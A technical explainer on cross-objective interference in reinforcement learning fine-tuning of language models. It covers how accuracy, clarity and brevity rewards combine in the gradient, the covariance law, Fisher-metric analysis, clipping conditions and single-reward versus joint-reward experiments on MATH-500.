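# Interference between objectives in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: how to tell whether reward terms move a model together or against each other

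## Training one model on several rewards

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes responses, a rule or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually want a response that solves the problem, is clear enough to follow, and is no longer than necessary. Each of these objectives has its own reward function, and one training run has to improve all of them. Sometimes every score rises, but in other runs one score falls while another rises. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls this cross-objective interference. Diagnosing it requires knowing how the algorithm combines several rewards into a single update.

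### The training loop

A language model can be treated as a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, that assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, each round of training the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems uses 64 problems and samples eight responses, called *rollouts*, to each. A rollout is at most 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reward functions score every rollout. A rollout's *advantage* is its score minus the average for the same problem, often rescaled. An update then makes rollouts with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and the next round samples from the updated policy.

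Training in this loop shifts probability among responses that the policy can already sample, and it provides no examples of better ones.

The update follows the *policy gradient*. If $s(x,y)$ is the score of a response and $V(\theta)$ the average score the policy earns, then

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,s(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

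The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of $y$ fastest, and the score $s$ sets how far to move along it. Subtracting a number from $s$ leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the number does not depend on $y$, and it can make estimates from a few samples less noisy. This is why training programs use advantages instead of raw scores.

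REINFORCE estimates this gradient from samples and takes a step along it. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and computes each rollout's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Clipping drops a token from the gradient once its probability has moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, for instance by more than 20% relative to the policy that produced the samples. A KL penalty lowers the training objective in proportion to the trained policy's divergence from a *reference policy*, a fixed model that is usually the starting point of the run.

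The divergence in question is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For two policies $q$ and $p$ and a given prompt,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $q$ puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under $p$. It is not symmetric. Suppose the only possible responses are one short answer and one long answer, and the short answer has probability 0.5 under $p$ and 0.9 under $q$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ is about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is about 0.51. Reports of a KL divergence therefore need to state the order of the distributions. The value is a kind of distance and doesn't show in which direction the distributions differ.

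### Scalarization, and why the gradients add

The loop needs one score per response, so a developer who uses several rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ has to combine them. Any rule for doing this is called *scalarization*. The usual choice is a weighted sum, $s=\sum_i w_i r_i$, with weights that the developer fixes in advance. Lu and colleagues compared weighting three objectives about equally with giving accuracy a weight of 0.5 or 0.25 and splitting the rest evenly between the other two. The rule can also be nonlinear. For example, a developer can count a reward for short responses only when the response is correct.

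For a weighted sum under plain REINFORCE, the gradient splits neatly. Put the sum into the policy gradient and move the weights outside the expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta V=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\Big]=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_\theta V_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the average of reward $i$. Lu and colleagues give the same argument for rewards that arrive over many time steps. This is the reason for comparing the objectives' gradients at all: the joint step really is the sum of the steps that each objective would take from the same point, scaled by the weights. But it holds at that point only. After one step on accuracy alone the model is somewhere else, with different gradients, so a policy trained on the sum need not resemble an average of policies trained separately.

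### What breaks the linearity

Clipping breaks this linearity because the decision to drop a token depends on the combined advantage. Suppose a rollout has an advantage of +1 for accuracy and −0.4 for brevity, which sum to +0.6, and contains a token whose probability has already risen by 30%. The combined advantage is positive, so clipping drops the token. If the model were trained on brevity alone, the advantage would be negative, so the token would stay in and the update would push its probability back down. The sum of the separate gradients therefore contains a term that the joint gradient lacks. To keep the linearity that their weighting method relied on, Lu and colleagues raised the clipping limits so high that clipping practically never happened, and they left the KL penalty out of the rewards. Such a penalty would add a gradient term that belongs to none of the objectives.

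Group normalization has a subtler effect. Write $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of reward $i$ within a group of rollouts, $\sigma_s$ for that of the combined score, and $A_i$ for the advantage that objective $i$ would have if normalized by itself. The advantage that GRPO computes from the weighted sum is then

$$A=\frac{s-\bar s}{\sigma_s}=\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_s}\,A_i .$$

The fixed weight $w_i$ has become $w_i\sigma_i/\sigma_s$, which changes from prompt to prompt and depends, through $\sigma_s$, on how all the rewards vary together. If all eight rollouts for a problem are correct and clear, only brevity varies. Then $\sigma_s$ equals $w_i\sigma_i$ for brevity, so brevity's effective weight is 1 whether the developer set $w_i$ to 0.5 or 0.05.

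Normalizing the sum also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The normalized advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the two totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. So a rollout that satisfies both rewards when the other satisfies neither is reinforced no more than a rollout that is ahead on only one reward. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that summing before normalizing gives different combinations of rewards the same advantage.

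Liu and colleagues address this by normalizing each reward separately and adding the resulting advantages. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this change, the gradient is again a weighted sum over objectives if one ignores clipping, but each term is now the gradient of that objective's *normalized* advantage, not of its average reward. GRPO without the division by $\sigma_s$ is also linear, because subtracting a mean is a linear operation. So "the gradient of the accuracy objective" can refer to slightly different vectors in different papers, depending on what the training program normalized and when.

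### Accuracy, clarity and brevity

Much of the evidence on interference comes from one family of experiments with three objectives on mathematics problems. Yining Lu is first author of the two main papers. The main problem set is MATH-500, a collection of competition problems with known answers. Short programs compute all three rewards, each of which is 0 or 1. Lu and Jiang chose programs over learned judges because a judge's scoring errors would add noise to the rewards.

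In the 2025 paper, the accuracy reward checks for an exact match with the reference answer. The clarity reward checks for explicit reasoning steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". The brevity reward, which both papers call conciseness, compares the response's length with the average length of earlier rollouts.

Lu and Jiang write that their rules follow the earlier ones, and they give more detail. The accuracy reward is 1 if the last boxed answer in the response matches the reference (mathematics datasets use a LaTeX box command to mark the final answer). The clarity reward requires a non-empty boxed answer and visible structure, meaning at least two numbered items or bullets, or at least two sequence words such as "first" and "then". The brevity reward is 1 if the response has fewer tokens than the running average over all training rollouts so far.

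Two features of these rules matter for everything measured with them. The first is the box. A response without one scores 0 on accuracy and on clarity, however sound its mathematics and however readable its prose. A model that merely learns to box its answers will therefore improve on clarity, and on accuracy too wherever it already had the right answer. Some of the agreement between the two objectives comes from the way the rules were programmed and would appear even if correct reasoning and clear reasoning had nothing to do with each other. (The clarity rule, for its part, is a test for list markers and a few words, so it can give a muddled solution full marks.)

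The other is that the target for brevity keeps moving. As responses get shorter the average falls, so a response of 300 tokens that earned the reward early in training may miss it later. The pressure to shorten doesn't stop at any length, and in Lu and Jiang's run on brevity alone responses shrank to about two tokens. The score is also hard to interpret. Before the first training step there is no average, so every response scores 1. The objective therefore starts at its maximum and can only fall or stay level, even while responses become much shorter. Each run keeps its own average, so two runs with a brevity score of 0.95 can have quite different response lengths. Length in tokens is safer to compare, and Lu and colleagues report it instead of the score.

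An invented example shows the rules and the weighted sum at work. Suppose the running average is 400 tokens and the model gives four responses to one problem, the first three with a boxed answer. With equal weights and GRPO's normalization the result is:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in steps, 520 tokens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | +0.5 |
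| Correct, no steps, 180 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, in steps, 350 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.5 |
| No boxed answer, 900 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as either correct answer. If the weight on accuracy is raised to 0.5 and the other two weights are set to 0.25, the wrong answer's advantage drops to zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it. Accuracy may still improve under either weighting, because the update also changes the probabilities of the other responses. Whether it does depends on how the accuracy reward varies with the combined score across all the responses. Lu and Jiang express this relation as a covariance law.

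### Four levels at which objectives can agree

When researchers call two objectives "synergistic" or "conflicting", they may have any of four different things in mind.

The most direct way to tell whether rewards work together or against each other is to compare them on the same responses. Anyone with the logs of a training run can compute their covariance, which shows whether rollouts that score well on accuracy also tend to score well on clarity. Researchers can also check whether the objectives' gradients point the same way in parameter space, usually by measuring the cosine of the angle between them. A third method is to train a policy on each objective and use the KL divergence to measure how far apart the policies end up. A fourth is to test whether accuracy on unseen problems rises or falls when training includes the other rewards. Only these test scores directly measure the harm that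 a developer wants to avoid, though the other three measures might explain or predict it.

Agreement at one of these levels does not guarantee agreement at another, and it is fairly easy to see why. Between rewards and gradients stand the model's shared parameters. For a single prompt, the inner product of two objectives' gradients is

$$\langle\nabla V_1,\nabla V_2\rangle=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\big[A_1(y)\,A_2(y')\,\langle\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\rangle\big],$$

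with $y$ and $y'$ sampled independently and $A_i$ here meaning the reward minus its average. The expression involves pairs of *different* responses. Making one response more probable also changes the probability of others that resemble it, so two rewards that are uncorrelated across rollouts can still have aligned gradients, or opposed ones.

A gradient describes one small step, but a trained policy results from hundreds of steps, each taken from a different point, so two objectives that agree at first may disagree later. A low KL divergence between two trained policies is also ambiguous, because it could mean that both moved the same way or that neither moved much.

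The boxed answer shows that a small difference between policies can produce a large difference in scores. Two policies could write identical 500-token solutions, except that one boxes its answer 95% of the time and the other 5%. The KL divergence between them is about 2.65 nats per response, or 0.005 per token, which could look like no difference on a plot of per-token divergence. Yet under Lu and Jiang's rules, the first policy's accuracy can reach 0.95, while the second's cannot exceed 0.05. A policy can also reword everything it writes and still get the same answers right, so a large divergence can leave the score unchanged.

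Measurements support some of this. Lu and Jiang tracked the cosines between objectives' gradients on three models and found them mostly at or above zero, even though interference was common in their runs. The word "orthogonal" adds to the confusion. Lu and colleagues describe brevity as orthogonal to accuracy and clarity, based on KL divergences between separately trained policies. A KL divergence does not measure an angle, so only measuring the gradients of those objectives could show whether they were at right angles.

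## Theory: when raising one reward raises or lowers another

Rewarding brevity can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model's current responses. It lowers accuracy if the short answers are mostly guesses, and raises it if the long answers are mostly rambling failed attempts. Lu and Jiang give a formula that calculates the change in each objective after one small update from the scores of the model's current responses.

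### The covariance law

The derivation replaces the real training step with an idealized one. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the current probability of response $y$ and $s(y)$ its combined score. The new policy $\pi^+$ is the distribution that solves

$$\pi^+=\arg\max_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[s(y)]-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}.$$

The new distribution should earn a high score, but moving away from $\pi$ incurs a penalty, which is larger when the step size $\eta$ is small. The model's parameters do not appear in this problem. The maximum is over all distributions, so the probability of each response can change on its own.

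Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives $\log(q(y)/\pi(y))=\eta s(y)+\text{constant}$. Hence

$$\pi^+(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\eta s}\big].$$

The step multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta s)$ and rescales. For small $\eta$, the exponential is about $1+\eta s(y)$ and $Z$ is about $1+\eta\bar s$, where $\bar s$ is the average score, so $\pi^+(y)\approx\pi(y)\,[1+\eta(s(y)-\bar s)]$. Multiplying by the reward $r_m(y)$ and summing over responses gives the change in objective $m$:

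$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^+}[r_m]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_m]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}(r_m,s)+O(\eta^2).$$

Under the covariance law, an objective rises if the responses that do well on it also tend to have high combined scores, and falls if they tend to have low ones. The law is approximate, but its error shrinks with the square of the step size. For bounded rewards and a small enough step, the sign of the covariance between the objective and the combined score therefore determines whether the objective rises or falls.

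Population genetics has an older form of the same law. In the Price equation, as *The Price equation program* (2018) presents it, selection changes the average of a trait by the covariance of that trait with fitness. In fine-tuning, responses correspond to individuals, their probabilities to frequencies, and the combined score to fitness. If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes a variance, so mean fitness rises by its variance. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) gives this case as Fisher's theorem. A small idealized step therefore cannot lower a language model's average combined score, even if some objectives fall. If the weights are positive, the objectives cannot all fall at once.

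With many prompts, the change is the average of the covariances *within* each prompt. Pooling all rollouts first can give a different number. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on an easy problem and 10% of the time on a hard one, and its answers are also brief 90% and 10% of the time, with no relation between accuracy and brevity on either problem. The pooled covariance is +0.16, but the average within-prompt covariance is zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the score keeps the sign of each prompt's covariance but changes how much each prompt counts, so it can change the sign of the average.

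For a weighted sum of rewards, the covariance splits into pairs:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)=w_m\,\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\neq m}w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j).$$

A reward's own variance always helps to raise it, so two rewards with negative covariance can still improve together, as long as neither has too much weight.

For 0/1 rewards, like those in Lu and Jiang's mathematics runs, if a fraction $v$ of responses is correct, the covariance of accuracy with the score is $v(1-v)$ times the difference between the average score of correct responses and that of wrong ones. So accuracy rises exactly when correct responses have the higher average score. In the earlier table of four rollouts, the update reinforced a wrong answer as strongly as two correct ones. But the correct responses average 0.67 and the wrong ones 0.33, so an idealized step still raises accuracy, by $0.083\eta$.

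With only two such rewards and equal weights, neither can fall to first order. Every correct response scores at least as high as every wrong one, because a correct response earns at least one of the two rewards and a wrong response earns at most one. This no longer holds with a third reward, because a wrong answer that is clear and short outscores a correct one that is neither. The factor $v(1-v)$ is about 0.02 on a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, so accuracy moves slowly there in either direction.

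### Four responses, two policies

In this example, a model has four possible responses to a problem. The table gives their rewards and their invented probabilities under two policies.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

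Under policy A, 50% of responses are correct, 40% are short and 10% are both. The covariance of accuracy and brevity is therefore $0.10-0.50\times0.40=-0.10$. Accuracy has a variance of 0.25, so with weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes accuracy by $\eta\,(0.25\,w_a-0.10\,w_b)$. Accuracy falls if $w_b > 2.5\,w_a$. Brevity has a variance of 0.24, so it falls if $w_a > 2.4\,w_b$. Between those limits, both improve despite the negative covariance.

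Under policy B, 70% of responses are correct, 60% are short and 50% are both, which gives a covariance of $0.50-0.42=+0.08$. Because the covariance is positive, no positive weights can make either objective fall. The reward functions are the same as before, so whether accuracy and brevity conflict depends on the policy.

Measured correlations between rewards change during training. With the training method in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026), the correlation between an accuracy reward and a format reward fell from about 0.98 at step 10 to 0.19 at step 500. In *CorrGRPO* (2026), the correlation between two coding rewards, one for programs that run and one for programs that pass their tests, rose as the model passed more tests.

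Idealized steps on a weighted sum of only accuracy and brevity could not turn policy A into policy B, though. For two 0/1 rewards, the covariance is the probability of "correct, short" times that of "wrong, long", minus the probability of "correct, long" times that of "wrong, short". Each step multiplies both products by the same factor, so the covariance keeps its sign. Changing the sign requires something else, such as another reward, learning that carries over from other prompts, or a scalarization that counts brevity only when the answer is correct.

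### One small step and many

The covariance law covers one small step and does not determine where training ends. For policy A with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 3 on brevity, accuracy's covariance with the score is $0.25-0.30=-0.05$, so accuracy falls at first. Repeating the idealized step many times, with $\eta$ small, takes accuracy from 0.50 down to about 0.475, after which it recovers and approaches 1. It recovers because the correct short response has the highest score under any positive weights, so it gains probability relative to all the others at every step and eventually takes nearly all of it.

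Lu and Jiang's own example has only two responses, or modes, and the loss is permanent. Suppose one is a correct 400-token solution and the other a wrong 50-token guess, with a weight of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity. The solution then scores 0.4 and the guess 0.6. If $p_t$ is the probability of the guess after $t$ steps, each step multiplies the odds of a guess, $p_t/(1-p_t)$, by $e^{0.6\eta}/e^{0.4\eta}=e^{0.2\eta}$, so the log-odds rise by $0.2\eta$. With $\eta=1$ and a starting guess rate of 10%, the model guesses half of the time after 11 steps and 90% of the time after 22. Accuracy keeps falling towards zero while the combined score keeps rising.

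The covariance of accuracy with the score in this example is $-0.2\,p_t(1-p_t)$, which is negative at every stage, as the law requires. Its size is less informative. It is −0.018 when the model guesses 10% of the time, −0.05 at the halfway point and −0.018 again at 90%. By the time 99.9% of responses are guesses it is −0.0002, which is hard to tell from zero in a finite sample. A covariance near zero can thus mean that an objective is safe or that it has already collapsed. (In Lu and Jiang's training runs, some objectives fell although their covariance was rarely negative.)

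A KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy would eventually stop the drift. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$, the log-odds can move by at most $0.2/\beta$. The coefficient of 0.001 that Lu and Jiang list for their runs would allow a shift of 200, while going from 10% to 90% guesses takes a shift of only 4.4.

The two examples differ in whether the policy can produce a response that is good on every objective. If it can, the idealized step eventually reaches that response, and the interference is temporary. This condition is probably fragile for the mathematics rewards, because the brevity target keeps changing.

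### From covariances to gradients

How the gradients of two objectives relate to the covariance of their rewards depends on how one measures angles in parameter space. The ordinary inner product treats all parameters alike. But a change of 0.01 in one parameter may transform what the model writes, while the same change in another does almost nothing. The *Fisher metric* measures a change in the parameters by its effect on the policy. For a small change $\delta$,

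$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta,\qquad F=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,(\nabla\log\pi_\theta)^\top\big].$$

The *natural gradient*, $F^{-1}\nabla V$, is the direction that raises $V$ fastest for a given KL divergence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to work by Amari in 1998 and Kakade in 2001. A natural-gradient step on objective 2 changes objective 1, to first order, by the inner product $\nabla V_1^\top F^{-1}\nabla V_2$ per unit of step size.

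Consider now a policy with one free parameter per response, so that $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. The component of $\nabla V_i$ for response $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r_i(y)-\bar r_i)$, and the Fisher matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) derives. Multiplying this matrix by the centred reward $r_i-\bar r_i$ gives back exactly $\nabla V_i$, so the centred reward *is* the natural gradient. (The matrix has no true inverse, because adding the same number to every $\theta_y$ leaves the policy unchanged, but that freedom does not affect the result.) The two inner products are then

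$$\text{Fisher: }\sum_y\pi(y)\,(r_1-\bar r_1)(r_2-\bar r_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(r_1,r_2),\qquad\text{ordinary: }\sum_y\pi(y)^2\,(r_1-\bar r_1)(r_2-\bar r_2).$$

Under the Fisher metric, the alignment of the gradients and the covariance of the rewards are the same quantity, and the cosine is the correlation coefficient. The natural-gradient step also coincides with the idealized step of the covariance law. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes it in the same form, as multiplying each probability by an exponential of its value. (For small steps, this covariance also determines how far apart two policies move, in KL divergence, if each trains on one of the rewards.)

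The ordinary inner product weights each response by its *squared* probability. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derived that formula to study why training makes a model's outputs less varied. Squaring gives common responses so much more influence than rare ones that it can reverse the inner product's sign. The next table shows this for a third invented policy that is usually correct and usually long. It lists the change in each probability, per unit of $\eta$, after a small step on brevity alone.

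| Response | Probability | Natural-gradient step | Ordinary gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 0.60 | −0.186 | −0.080 |
| Correct, short | 0.30 | +0.207 | +0.078 |
| Wrong, long | 0.09 | −0.028 | +0.002 |
| Wrong, short | 0.01 | +0.007 | +0.001 |
| Change in accuracy | | +0.021 | −0.003 |

Accuracy and brevity have a covariance of +0.021 (correlation +0.15), but the ordinary inner product of their gradients is about −0.003 (cosine −0.09). Short responses are correct 97% of the time and long ones 87%, so shifting probability from long to short responses should improve accuracy, and with the natural gradient it does. An ordinary gradient step on brevity acts mainly on the two common responses. It takes probability from the long correct response but directly changes the long wrong one very little, and once the probabilities are rescaled, the long wrong response gains slightly.

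This pair of objectives is mildly conflicting when measured by gradients and mildly synergistic when measured by rewards. Each measure is correct for the step it describes, but actual training takes neither step exactly. It estimates ordinary gradients from a few rollouts, then usually passes them to an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales every parameter separately. A measured cosine also contains sampling noise.

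### Shared parameters

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out the effect of shared parameters for a simple model. Each response has a vector of features $\phi(y)$, and its logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is the inner product of $\phi(y)$ with the parameters. During gradient ascent with very small steps, the logit changes at the rate

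$$\frac{d}{dt}\langle\phi(y),\theta\rangle=\pi(y)A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2+\sum_{z\neq y}\pi(z)A(z)\,\langle\phi(z),\phi(y)\rangle,$$

where $A$ is the reward minus its average. The sum collects the influence of all other responses, each in proportion to how far its features overlap with those of $y$. If the features mostly encode length, a short wrong answer can become more probable because short correct answers earned high rewards.

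In an extreme case, the way a policy is parameterized can reverse the effect on accuracy that the covariance law predicts. Suppose policy A has a single parameter that controls only length, so that raising it multiplies the probability of both short responses by the same factor. The derivative of accuracy with respect to this parameter is the covariance of accuracy and brevity, −0.10, and the derivative of brevity is its own variance, 0.24. With a weight of 0.5 on each reward, the joint gradient is +0.07, so training shortens the responses and accuracy falls. With the same rewards and weights, the covariance law predicts that accuracy rises by $0.075\eta$. Brevity lowers accuracy here once its weight exceeds 0.42 times that of accuracy, compared with 2.5 times under the law. Switching to the Fisher metric would not help, because with one parameter it changes only the size of the step. The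 predictions differ because the law assumes that the model can make correct answers more probable at a given length, which this model cannot do.

Real networks lie somewhere between that model and one with a free parameter per response. Petrenko and colleagues note that their simple formula becomes much more complex for transformers, the networks behind language models. A covariance computed from training logs therefore predicts how an idealized model would behave, and how well that prediction applies to a real network depends on which responses the network can distinguish. Lu and Jiang also prove a version for real network parameters and natural-gradient steps, which requires the Fisher inner product of an objective's gradient with the whole update, including any KL penalty, to be positive. That inner product reduces to a covariance only if every response has its own parameter.

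### When the law survives clipping

Clipping could delete the very terms of the update that were helping an objective. Lu and Jiang give a condition under which it does no such harm. Let $G$ be the gradient of the combined advantage without clipping and $G^{\text{clip}}$ the gradient with it. Suppose that the update without clipping improves objective $m$ at a rate of at least $\kappa_m>0$. Then the update with clipping does not lower the objective to first order if

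$$\big\|F^{-1/2}(G-G^{\text{clip}})\big\|\;\le\;\frac{\kappa_m}{\big\|F^{-1/2}\nabla V_m\big\|}.$$

The left side is the size, in the Fisher metric, of what clipping removes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, clipping can lower the objective's rate of improvement by at most this size times the length of the objective's gradient. The condition keeps this reduction below $\kappa_m$.

On the first gradient step after sampling, clipping removes nothing because no probability has moved yet. Clipping removes more when a training run takes many steps on the same rollouts or uses a high learning rate, and most when the clipped tokens come from rollouts with large advantages. An objective that was barely improving has a small $\kappa_m$, so clipping can most easily stop it from improving. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an objective can still improve when the inequality fails. Lu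 and Jiang's evidence that clipping is harmless in practice is indirect. They found that interference affected largely the same models under GRPO as under REINFORCE without clipping.

### Why the same rewards might work on one model and fail on another

In Lu and Jiang's experiments, interference depended strongly on the model. The covariance law can register such a difference once it shows up in the rewards, but it doesn't explain where the difference comes from. For that they turn to the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires a constant $\mu>0$ such that

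$$\tfrac12\,\|\nabla V(\theta)\|^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(V^*-V(\theta)\big),$$

where $V^*$ is the highest achievable value of the combined score. It means that the gradient can vanish only at the maximum. Wherever the model still has room to improve, there is a slope to climb, and the slope is steeper the further the model is from the top. Training then cannot stall at a policy that satisfies only the easy objectives.

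Lu and Jiang derive such an inequality from three assumptions. Scores are bounded, and a single best response beats every other by some margin. As long as the policy is not optimal, no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$. And the gradient contributions of the tokens within a response point in broadly the same direction, with a cosine of at least $c>0$ between any two, so that they reinforce each other and do not cancel. They consider the assumption about token gradients the strong one and expect it to vary between models. Their constant is

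$$\mu=\frac{1}{2B}\left(\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\,s^*\gamma-2B\sigma_{\max}\right).$$

Here $p^*$ is the current probability of the best response, $s^*$ is its score, and $B$ is the bound on scores. The number $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a unit change in the parameters can move the logits. The number $\gamma$ is larger when the token gradients point in similar directions and when even the least effective parameter change moves the logits noticeably.

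This suggests why the same rewards could succeed on one model and fail on another. Training strongly pulls a model towards correct, clear and short solutions if it already writes some. A model that almost never does, or whose token gradients cancel, may get stuck writing responses that are merely short and tidy.

As a theorem, however, the result gives no guarantee. If no token has a probability above $1-\epsilon$, a response of $L$ tokens has a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^L$, so $p^*/(1-p^*)$ is at most $1/(L\epsilon)$. Lu and Jiang's formula for $\gamma$ is at most about $\sqrt{L}\,\epsilon\,\sigma_{\max}$. The positive term in the brackets is therefore at most about $B\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt L$, which is always less than the $2B\sigma_{\max}$ subtracted from it. So $\mu$ is negative at every policy that still has room to improve. When $\mu$ is negative, the inequality holds for any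 model, because its left side cannot be negative. The theorem also assumes a single best response, which fits 0/1 rewards poorly because many different solutions earn the full reward.

Lu and Jiang regard the theorem as mainly explanatory. Its token-level terms take too much compute to calculate for modern language models. They built a less compute-intensive approximation into training, but it did not bring the gains they hoped for. They also note that a favourable $\mu$ would ensure an improvement only in the combined score, which can rise while one of its objectives falls.

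Shang and colleagues provide firmer support for the role of the best response's starting probability. They prove that, even with exact gradients, training can stall for an arbitrarily long time at a mediocre response if the best one is rare enough at the start. This happens because the rate at which a response's logit grows includes the factor $\pi(y)$, the response's current probability. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.50, and all others have reward −1. If no two responses share features, the mediocre response's logit initially grows about 40 times as fast as the best one's. The idealized step of the covariance law avoids this stall because it moves the odds in favour of the best response by the same factor every time.

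Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two formatting instructions at once, with half a point for each. When the model followed one instruction much more often than the other at the start, it sometimes learned only that one. A reward given only for following both could then teach it both. On some unequal pairs, though, partial credit taught both instructions quickly and the stricter reward failed. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both kinds of reward tended to work.

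## Controlled experiments: training on one reward and on all of them

If accuracy falls while a model trains on accuracy, clarity and brevity together, the other two rewards may be the cause, or accuracy might have fallen anyway because reinforcement learning is unstable. To separate these explanations, Lu and Jiang trained the same model on each reward alone and on all three together, then compared the scores on unseen problems.

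### One reward at a time

The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model that had not been trained to follow instructions. It was trained on 300 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and tested on another 100, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens. Each run lasted 315 steps of REINFORCE without clipping, with a test every five steps. The joint run weighted the three rewards equally. The table shows averages over three random seeds, and the final scores are averages over the last five tests.

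| Rewards used | Accuracy, steps 20–40 | Final accuracy | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.020 | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.506 | 0.535 | 0.893 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.416 | 0.134 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Brevity only | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three | 0.465 | 0.359 | 0.992 | 113 |

The rewards help each other unequally. Training on accuracy alone raised clarity to 0.893, achieving 94% of the gain from training on clarity itself. Training on clarity alone achieved only 22% of the accuracy gain from training on accuracy. The imbalance is greater between accuracy and brevity. The accuracy reward halved the length of responses, while the brevity reward left responses too short to contain a boxed answer.

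The effects also change over time. In the clarity-only runs, accuracy peaked at about 0.48 and then fell most of the way back. Someone who stopped these runs at step 40 would conclude that the clarity reward greatly improves accuracy. Even with the brevity reward, accuracy rose from 0.02 to about 0.15 by step 10 before it collapsed.

The inner product of two gradients and the covariance of two rewards are both symmetric, so neither measure, taken once at the start of training, could have predicted the lopsided final scores. To first order, a plain gradient step on accuracy helps clarity exactly when a step on clarity helps accuracy. The lopsidedness must therefore come from later steps, after the separately trained policies had diverged.

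### Learning to stop and to box the answer

The starting accuracy of 0.02 is probably a poor measure of how much mathematics the model knew. Its responses averaged 989 tokens under a cap of 1,024, so most must have reached or come close to the cap. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT, started at an accuracy of 0.48 with responses of about 530 tokens. Lyu (2026) found the same problem in *Same Answer, New Box*, a study of how much reinforcement learning improves answers and how much it only changes their format. Nearly all outputs of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model in that study ran to the limit, even though it was 2,048 tokens.

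Such a model can become much more accurate just by finishing its solution and boxing the answer, which both the accuracy and clarity rewards require. This probably explains why the clarity reward, which doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, produced 81% of the accuracy gain that the accuracy reward had produced by steps 20–40.

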